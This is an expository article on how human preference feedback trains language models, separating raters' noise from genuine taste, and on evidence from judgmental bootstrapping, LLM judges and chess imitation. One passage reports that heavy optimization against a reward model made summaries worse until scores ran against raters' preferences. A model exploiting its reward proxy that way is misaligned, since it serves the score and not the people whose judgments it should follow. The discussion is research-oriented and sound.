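# Correcting inconsistency in human feedback without overriding what overseers want

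## How human feedback trains a model, and the kinds of inconsistency in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity in an explanation or tact in a refusal. The judgments come from overseers, the people whose judgments should steer an AI system, whether by rating outputs or by giving instructions. An overseer who labels or scores outputs for a dataset is a rater.

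Raters contradict one another, and the same rater sometimes answers the same question differently. Training smooths out much of this variation by replacing the raters' actual answers with the regular pattern that a statistical model finds in them. Research on expert judgment since the 1960s gives this approach some support. It has found that a model fitted to an expert's past judgments is often more accurate than the expert, because the model leaves out the expert's random error. But an unusual answer may be exactly what the rater wants, and smoothing it away then overrides the rater. Telling error from preference starts with understanding how the training works and what kinds of inconsistency the feedback contains.

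### From comparisons to scores

Developers begin with a language model that can already continue text fluently and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Next, the developers have people compare answers, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. In an early project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors did the writing and rating. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A collection of such judgments is called a preference dataset.

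A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into scores. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and attach one that outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. The dataset contains no correct scores to copy, only choices. The link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

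Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, so a rater should choose A 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

Training reverses this calculation, working from raters' choices to scores. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability the current scores gave to the rater's choice and adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that probability. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a vote for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the total effects cancel and the gap stays at about 1.

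Developers then use the scores to train the language model. The model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in the early systems, usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, developers add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, light optimization against the scores improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues show.

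Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. No such check exists for the pace or creativity of a story, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why human comparisons are still necessary. People can also reasonably disagree about such qualities.

### What the formula does with a dissenting vote

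The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. It gives each response a single score for all raters and treats any vote against the higher-scoring response as chance variation. The earlier 73–27 split could arise because each of the 100 raters has a 73% chance of picking A, or because 73 raters always choose A and 27 always choose B. The fitted gap between the scores is 1 in both cases. Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. They warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward model and produce a system poorly aligned with the people it should serve.

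If the votes are weighted coin tosses, smoothing helps a great deal. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the comparisons. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, though the low end is poor given that guessing gets 50% on a two-way choice. Their confidence changed more, with predicted probabilities moving closer to 0.5. Arithmetic explains both results. If 73% of votes favor A and 30% of all votes then flip at random, A still receives 59%. The gap between the responses, measured in log-odds, shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, but accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, and that is still A.

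Random flips are an unusually mild form of error because they affect votes for A and votes for B at the same rate. Unlike random flips, the votes of the 27 raters who always choose B all go one way. The reward model still ranks A first for these raters, so a language model trained to maximize the score will give them responses like A.

### Bias, and three kinds of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out a vocabulary for these differences in their 2021 book *Noise*. Bias is error that points the same way on average. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. A simple identity connects them, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate for doctors who plan radiation treatment:

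mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a response deserves a 5 and three raters give it 6, 7 and 8. Their errors are 1, 2 and 3, and the average of the squared errors is 4.67. The average error is 2, so bias² is 4. The errors differ from that average by −1, 0 and 1, so noise² is 0.67, and the two parts add up to 4.67. Averaging the scores of more raters like these would shrink the 0.67 toward zero but leave the 4 unchanged.

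Measuring bias requires a criterion, an independent standard such as the true 5 in this example, but measuring noise does not. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explained that an organization can measure its noise by giving many employees the same case and looking at the spread of their answers, without knowing which answer is correct. This is useful for preference data, where often nobody can supply a correct answer.

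The book divides noise into level, pattern and occasion noise. The table shows all three in invented scores from three raters, who each rate the same three responses out of ten, then rate them again a week later.

| Rater | Response A (first, second) | Response B (first, second) | Response C (first, second) | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 7 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 7, 5 | 5 |
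| Cara | 6, 6 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| All three | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ana's average for each response is exactly two points above Cara's. This is level noise, a difference in overall generosity. Ben's average generosity lies between theirs, but he puts the responses in the opposite order, with C at the top and A at the bottom. A stable difference in how a person responds to particular cases is pattern noise. Ben also preferred C to B in the first week and B to C in the second. Occasion noise is the book's term for this kind of change within one person, which can come from mood, fatigue or haste. Measured as variance around each response's average, the table contains 0.67 of level noise, 1.33 of stable pattern noise and 0.44 of occasion noise. (Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, which gives 0.67 and 1.78.)

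Pairwise comparison by itself removes level noise. Ana and Cara disagree about every score but would vote the same way on every pair. Pattern noise and occasion noise still enter the dataset. Four of the six votes between A and C go to A, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into a 67% chance of preferring A, even though each of the three raters voted the same way every time on that pair.

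Suppose now that A is long and thorough, C is short, and Ben likes short answers. His pattern noise is then his taste. Sibony and Sunstein, in a summary of the main ideas of *Noise*, write that pattern noise "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals" and that in many cases it is the largest of the three kinds. They still count it as a fault in a courtroom, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means variability an organization does not want when it is trying to speak with one voice, and that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. By that test, Ben's scores are noise if he is applying a company's style guide, but information if the assistant is going to work for Ben.

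Some statisticians now include this distinction in their models. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) start from one true label per item and add a term for each rater's stable, personal reading of it, separate from the item's difficulty, the rater's general error-proneness and momentary slips. They tried the approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when that meant a departure from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant a label that its own author later rejected. The method partly produces the first figure, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items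 from the pattern of labels itself. Even so, people who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items mostly stood by their answers.

### How much raters agree

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that luck. Cohen's kappa, the best known, is

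kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 73% agreement, with 50% expected by chance, gives (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. Zero means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four LLM judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people) agreed 84.3% of the time on how well an answer's claims matched its sources. But 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported", and two judges who each gave that label at random 86% of the time would both give it in 74% of cases.

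We cannot tell from an agreement rate, corrected or not, why people disagree. If two raters agree 73% of the time and disagree only because one of them slips from an answer they share, each gives that answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But two raters picked at random would also agree 73% of the time if 84% of people firmly wanted one thing and 16% firmly wanted another.

The early RLHF projects reported modest agreement rates. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), two labelers picked the same best response out of four 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Chance agreement is 25%, so the kappas are roughly 0.17 and 0.28. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). InstructGPT's training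 labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement was lower in Anthropic's first large dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls it poor. When new raters judged items from that dataset for *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), they matched the original labels 59% of the time, a kappa of about 0.18.

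Some recent datasets look far more consistent. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, for HelpSteer3-Preference, an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. They recruited and screened specialists, which no doubt helped. But they also collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. The 0.89 covers only the ratings left after this filtering. Similarly, *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.70 and the removal of 15% of its samples because raters could not reach consensus.

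Without that kind of filtering, agreement rates are similar to those from 2020. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 51% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. That works out to about 68% agreement between any two raters, and an alpha of 0.35. The highest recent agreement among human raters was nearly 80%, on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025). Some of the disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them.

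A filter like the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference would discard Ben's votes as outliers if enough other raters sided with Ana and Cara. With only these three raters, it could discard the comparison between A and C entirely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead collected such disagreement deliberately, putting 2,582 prompts to at least ten people each so that researchers could study how preferences vary on the same prompt. These opposite choices leave open which variations a model should remove.

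## Why a statistical model of an expert can beat the expert

Psychologists who study expert judgment can test whether removing some of the variation from an expert's judgments makes them more accurate. They can do this because many of the judgments they collect have a criterion, which is a known outcome to compare them with, such as whether a patient had the disease or whether a company went bankrupt.

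The usual way to strip it is to build a model of the judge. The researcher records an expert's judgments on many cases, along with the information the expert saw, and fits a formula that predicts the judgments from the information. The outcomes play no part in the fitting. The formula then takes the expert's place. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, because experts seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. (Developers do something similar when they fit a reward model to raters' choices.)

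### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg (1970) reported the classic test of this method in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He argued that clinicians may have a sound strategy but apply it unevenly from day to day, and that a formula could capture the strategy without the unevenness.

The data came from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who had been comparing clinicians with statistical formulas since the 1950s. Meehl had collected test profiles from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile held 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, using only the profiles, rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores. If they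 were right, a formula that merely added up the scores should have done badly.

Goldberg used exactly that sort of formula. For each clinician, a linear regression found the weights that best reproduced the clinician's own ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × (score 1) + b₂ × (score 2) + … + b₁₁ × (score 11)

Goldberg measured accuracy, or validity, as the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical clinician had a validity of .28 and the typical model .31. The gain was small but very consistent, as 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%) were less accurate than their own models, and the other four beat theirs by no more than about .01.

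In that comparison, each model rated the same profiles used to fit it. A regression fitted to only a few cases absorbs some of the clinician's random error into its weights, so Goldberg refitted the models on smaller and smaller samples and compared them with the clinicians on the remaining profiles. When he used half of the profiles for fitting, 86% of the models still beat the clinicians. The figure was 79% with a seventh of the profiles and 72% with a tenth, or about 86 profiles.

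### The lens model equation

To explain the result, Goldberg turned to an equation that other psychologists had worked out in 1964 from Egon Brunswik's "lens model". In Brunswik's picture, a judge sees the world through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The 11 test scores are the cues here. A researcher can run two regressions on them, one that predicts the judge's ratings and one that predicts the criterion. Each regression leaves residuals, the differences between the actual values and the predictions. The judge's validity, r_a, then breaks down as follows:

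r_a = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

All the terms are correlations. The table defines them and gives Goldberg's values for all 861 profiles, both for the typical clinician and for the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings.

| Term | What it measures | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion | .46 | .46 |
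| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own ratings | .77 | .89 |
| G | How closely the predictions of the two regressions agree | .68 | .72 |
| C | How closely the residuals of the two regressions agree | .08 | .13 |
| r_a | Validity of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| r_m | Validity of the model of the judge | .31 | .33 |

Re is set by the task and is the highest correlation with the diagnoses that any weighted sum of these 11 scores could reach, which is .46. G is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula. Rs is 1 when the judge's ratings follow fixed weights exactly. C is positive if, for instance, clinicians rate patients with an unusual combination of scores higher than their usual weights imply, and those patients turn out to be psychotic more often.

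The model's own validity follows in one step. Its predictions are a weighted sum of the cues, so they have no correlation with the part of the criterion that weighted sums cannot predict. They correlate with the predictable part at G, and the predictable part correlates with the whole criterion at Re. So r_m = G · Re, which is also what the equation gives for a judge with an Rs of 1. Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives the model's advantage:

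r_m − r_a = G · Re · (1 − Rs) − C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

The model gains G · Re · (1 − Rs) by being consistent. It loses the C term, any valid knowledge in the judge's ratings that a weighted sum of the cues doesn't capture. For the typical clinician, the gain is .68 × .46 × .23, or .072, and the loss is .08 × .89 × .64, or .046. The net gain is .026, or .028 in Goldberg's calculation from unrounded values. With the other terms unchanged, the model would outperform the clinician until C reached about .13.

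The same arithmetic explains the one large exception in Goldberg's data. On 181 profiles from one of the seven settings, the clinicians beat their models, .20 to .13. The typical clinician's weights there matched the best formula poorly (G was .24), and C was .19.

1 − Rs includes more than the judge's random error. Even a clinician who made no errors would have an Rs below 1 if they followed a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce, or if they reacted to something the researcher hadn't recorded. The regression residuals combine these effects with random error. To find out whether the residuals contain valid knowledge, the researcher has to compute C, which requires a criterion that preference data often lack.

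### Why modeling the average adds nothing

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and fitted a model to the averages. This time the judgments were slightly better than their model, .35 against .33. When 29 people rate the same patient, most of their random errors cancel, so Rs rises from .77 to .89 and the gain from consistency falls to .72 × .46 × .11, or .036, half of what it was for one clinician. The loss is .13 × .89 × .46, or .053, compared with .046 before. It doesn't shrink because averaging preserves knowledge that many clinicians share, even if no weighted sum captures it.

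The average was also more accurate than the typical clinician's model (.35 against .31). Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modeling one of them does. However, pooling requires all 29 clinicians to assess every new patient. A model of the average requires their judgments only once, when it is built, and is still more accurate than the typical clinician (.33 against .28).

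Averaging fewer raters' judgments leaves more noise for a model to remove. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review for forecasters, describes a university admissions committee with a median of five raters per applicant. A model of the committee's average ratings predicted the students' later success better than the averages themselves did. Preference datasets often have three to five ratings per comparison, and sometimes only one, so this evidence suggests that modeling would still help, provided that the disagreement is noise.

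### What the meta-analyses found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest collection of such studies, combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers published over five decades. The average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. Most of the tasks came from laboratories, often with only two or three cues, and were far more predictable than psychiatric diagnosis, with an average Re of .79. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity as G · Re and did not test the models on new cases, so the models' true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than .09.

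According to the equation, models do best when the cues predict the criterion well, the judge is inconsistent, and C is small. The task and the judge's experience also matter. Models had a larger advantage when the researcher gave judges the cue values than when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Models also did better when the cues overlapped little, and when the judges had little expertise and no opportunity to learn during the study.

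The models' lead shrank with expertise, from .11 over novices to .05 over people with some training and only .01 over experts. The experts' judgments also had a much higher C, .17 against .03 for the novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts can use information in ways that a linear model cannot capture. If so, a model of an expert still removes the noise, but the knowledge it loses nearly cancels that gain.

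A later meta-analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), kept only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which judges received feedback. It found an average gain of .07 over 52 tasks (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). It reports that models did better than people in 42 tasks, but its task-by-task figures show 35 gains, 6 ties at two decimal places and 11 losses. The average gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts.

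That gap between novices and experts is uncertain. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error in the studies that reported enough detail, the gains rose to .17 for novices and .22 for experts, which reverses the order. The two analyses cover somewhat different tasks. Only one study, on weather forecasting, gave novices and experts the same tasks, and the models and the people performed equally well in it.

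The evidence is weakest for the tasks most relevant to preferences, the four of 52 in which the criterion was subjective, meaning that the "right" answer was itself somebody's judgment. The average gain in these tasks was .03, with a confidence interval from −.19 to .25, so the data are compatible with a large gain or a large loss. The positive average also depends on a single experiment, in which 22 students guessed which of two bags a sequence of chips had come from and the models gained .15. Weighted by the number of judges, the other three tasks average slightly below zero: models gained .08 when the standard was one physician's view of how severe patients' heart failure was, gained .06 when it was professors' ratings of graduate students, and lost .05 when it was an expert's application of guidelines on prescribing antidepressants.

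### How little the weights matter

In a study that Armstrong reviews, 98 graduate students in psychology predicted the first-year grades of 110 others. In all 98 cases, a model built from one forecaster's predictions was more accurate than that forecaster. Most of the models were also more accurate than the average of all 98 people's forecasts. Averaging that many forecasts should have removed nearly all of the random error, so the models must have had some advantage beyond removing it.

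*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tests the noise explanation, which holds that a model of a judge works because it keeps the judge's good policy and drops the slips. If so, weights taken from an expert should do better than arbitrary weights. For each of five tasks, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each cue counted for or against. They also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale. Dawes calls such formulas improper because their weights were not chosen to fit the outcomes, and a model of a judge is improper in the same sense.

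The table shows the validities that Dawes reports.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
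| Worth of ellipses under a rule set by the experimenters | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks and came within .01 in a fourth. Equal weights did better in all five. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed very little to the models' success in these tasks.

The reason is that weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. If two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80, and each correlates at .95 with the plain sum X + Y. If the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are, the sums correlate even more closely. Dawes says the problem of finding the best weights has a "flat maximum", meaning that large changes in the weights near the best ones barely change the accuracy.

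Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues, and at knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but poor at combining them. Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease illustrates this. Pathologists coded nine features of biopsy slides from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula fitted to the survival times did predict them from the features the same pathologists had coded.

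That formula was fitted to outcomes. A model of the pathologists' overall ratings would learn only from those ratings, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list such a model, for three pathologists and 193 Hodgkin's cases, with a gain of −.01. The equation shows why, since the gain from consistency is G · Re · (1 − Rs). If the judge's weights have almost nothing to do with the outcome, G is near zero and perfect consistency adds almost nothing.

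Weights are interchangeable only if their signs match. Ana and Cara, two of the invented raters in the earlier example, might put different positive weights on answer length, and a single formula could serve both reasonably well. Ben likes short answers, so his weight on length is negative, and no formula with a positive weight on length will put his favorites first.

### The broken leg

A model of the judge contains only the cues the researcher gave it. Meehl called the resulting problem "broken-leg cues", and Armstrong explains it with a racehorse. A model that rates horses on their past results will still rate a champion highly on the day it breaks its leg, but a person looking over the field will not.

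Such cases may not show up in the validity figures. Suppose a judge rates 100 horses out of ten and is off by one point on every horse. A model of the judge is off by half a point on 99 horses and by eight points on the one with the broken leg. The judge's mean squared error is 1, and the model's is (99 × 0.25 + 64) / 100, or about 0.89. The model does better by this measure, even though it badly overrated the injured horse. Armstrong notes that no researcher had found broken-leg cues to be a serious problem in practice. But most of the studies measured accuracy across all cases, and a rare but serious error has little effect on that figure.

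When people regularly have information that the model lacks, C in the equation is higher. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of .13 in tasks where judges had to work out the cues for themselves, against .03 where the researcher supplied them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe several real cases in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. In one, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients in person predicted their outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. In another, a business study, managers knew things that the statistical model did not, and the researchers recommended a forecast of "50% model and 50% manager".

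Extra information doesn't guarantee better judgments, though. Dawes and colleagues also describe a study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers met the prisoners and had access to their files. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with whether a parolee failed within a year. A formula using three facts from the files (the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of .22.

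In the few settings where researchers had tried letting people correct the formula, people made the predictions worse. In one experiment, participants had to say which of several baseball players had won an award, and they knew a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time. These results concern predictions, where the formula's output and the person's answer are both estimates of the same fact.

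Dawes and colleagues recommend adding the missing information to the formula instead. If clinicians believe that a certain impression of a patient matters, they can record it as a further cue and test whether it improves the predictions. The history of the intensive care system supports this advice, since a later version was better than physicians at predicting which patients would survive their hospital stay. The advice works for cues that come up often enough to measure, but not for something like a broken leg that nobody has thought to record.

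Sometimes the model has the right cues but in the wrong form. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. As Dawes recounts, the officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios were heavily skewed, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. The officers' answers were the same in both analyses, but the first models had left part of the officers' skill in the residuals, where it was indistinguishable from error.

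### Misconceptions that judges share

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out a different limitation in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. A model of one judge evens out that judge's changing attention, and a model of several judges also evens out their individual quirks. This reduces noise but not bias. If the judges have "common misconceptions" about what a piece of information is worth, the model will weight that information wrongly too.

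In Goldberg's data, the average of 29 clinicians' judgments has little random error left, and its validity is .35. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scores reaches .46, and a formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reaches .44. Being more consistent would not have closed this gap, because the model of the clinicians' average is perfectly consistent and reaches only .33. The clinicians as a group were giving some of the scores the wrong weight, which Goldberg could see only because the diagnoses were on file.

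In an older example, from early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. In 1923 Henry Wallace drew on this work to argue that statistics could reveal how such experts think. Armstrong reports that the experts largely agreed with one another and that a model of a typical expert reproduced their ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Raters can therefore agree with one another, and a model can predict their ratings well, even when they all make the same mistake.

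A model can improve on its judges while repeating their mistake. Armstrong describes 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a warning sign (it correlated .49 with their predictions), but it had no relationship with actual assaults (−.03). Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study by the same research group, also with 40 patients, in which models of the clinicians gained .06. The models were better than the clinicians on average, but presumably still overestimated the risk from patients who seemed suspicious.

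When experts share a bias, the noise in their judgments may be the only protection for the people it harms. Armstrong's example is academic publishing, where experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings. Suppose a paper deserves a 7, a journal accepts papers rated 6 or higher, and the bias lowers the average reviewer's rating to 5. If ratings vary by two points either way, some reviewers will give the paper a 7, and its author can keep submitting it until one of them does. A model of the reviewers would give it a 5 every time, so the paper would never be published, even though the model's mean squared error would be lower than the reviewers'.

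Of the eleven studies in Armstrong's review, models were more accurate than the experts in eight, tied in two and did worse in one. In the study where they did worse, interviewers for the Israeli military rated more than 26,000 conscripts on their "probability of success", and the researchers checked the ratings against disciplinary offenses such as desertion over the next three years. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of .230 and the models' .216. Armstrong's explanation is that interviewers rated independent-minded conscripts higher, although there was no reason to expect independence to prevent disciplinary trouble, and the models applied this wrong rule more consistently. But the interviewers were asked to predict success, and staying out of trouble is only part of that. Independence may have been a good reason to expect a conscript to succeed, and the rule counts as a mistake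 because the researchers chose to measure success by disciplinary offenses.

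## Whether reward models and AI judges beat the people they learn from

A reward model stands in for its raters much as Goldberg's formulas stood in for clinicians. An LLM judge does the same job, often guided only by written instructions. Saying that such a model beats human raters can mean that it predicts a panel's verdict better than a single rater does, or that its verdicts are closer to the truth. Goldberg could test his models against the patients' diagnoses, but preference datasets rarely contain a more reliable standard than the panel's verdict.

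### Predicting the panel

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It needs at least three human raters who have labeled the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as the rater set aside. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the other raters' scores.)
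2. Count the items on which the LLM's share is at least as high as the rater's, then the items on which the rater's share is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts for both. Turn the two counts into percentages.
3. Test whether the LLM's percentage is significantly higher than the rater's percentage minus an allowance for the cost of hiring people. Calderon and colleagues allow 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.
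4. Repeat with each rater set aside in turn, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Because of the allowance, an LLM can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose it matches the other raters better than an expert does on 10% of items, equally well on 70%, and worse on 20%. The LLM then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, while the expert does at least as well as the LLM on 90%. With an allowance of 20 points, the LLM will win, given enough items.

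Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the task closest to RLHF, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every LLM tested passed for color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. All of them failed on four of ten aspects when assessing emotional support for queer teenagers.

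Passing can be easy when raters are inconsistent. In one dataset, crowdworkers sorted pairs of associated words into 16 types of relationship, and any two of them agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38% of items and still passed.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, an LLM that always gives the majority's label never loses a comparison, so it gets a perfect score. Among the three invented raters from earlier, Ana and Cara choose response A over response C, and Ben chooses C. An LLM that chooses A ties with Ana and Cara and beats Ben, whether Ben misread the responses or simply likes short answers. Calderon and colleagues recommend developing other methods for inherently subjective tasks and offer a variant of the test meant to respect minority opinions.

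*AlpacaEval*, an automatic chatbot evaluation from the GPT-4 era, separates the errors of human and LLM raters into bias and variance. It checked its LLM raters against four crowdworkers' choices on each of about 650 instructions. Agreement means matching the crowdworkers' majority. Bias is how often a rater's most common verdict over four tries differs from that majority, and variance is how often a single verdict differs from the rater's own most common one. The human figures treat the whole crowd as one rater.

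| Rater | Agreement | Bias | Variance | Chooses the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% | 68% |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 0% | 34.3% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% | 59% |
| A rule that always picks the longer response | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 predicted the majority slightly better than one crowdworker did, at about a twentieth of the price. Like Goldberg's models, it did better because it was more consistent. But most of its remaining disagreement with the majority was bias, which asking it again would not remove. Hiring more crowdworkers, however, would steadily reduce their disagreement with the majority.

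The crowdworkers have zero bias by definition, because their majority is the standard. All of their disagreement therefore counts as variance, including differences of taste. The rule in the last row shows the weakness of this standard, because it comes within four points of a person without reading the responses. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation suggests that the preference for length may be a bias of the crowdworkers themselves, and warns that they often favor style over factual accuracy.

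### Beating the players in the data

Chess ratings offer a way to compare a model with the people it learned from, because they depend on who wins. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, capping the ratings of the players in the data at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, well above every player they had learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players.

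The gain came from a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among the moves it predicts people might play. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it always plays the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. The model then plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time near 0.

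A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator without a low temperature cannot beat the best player in its data, because its average result is the average of theirs. They also prove that an imitator with a low temperature does better than a single expert who errs at random, which is the situation Goldberg had in mind.

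A vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose the same bad move, a model at low temperature chooses it every time. This may be why the third model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In the positions they could measure, the moves in the 1500 dataset were also less varied. They add that their method only removes errors, and that they have no evidence that it produces ideas a human expert could not reach.

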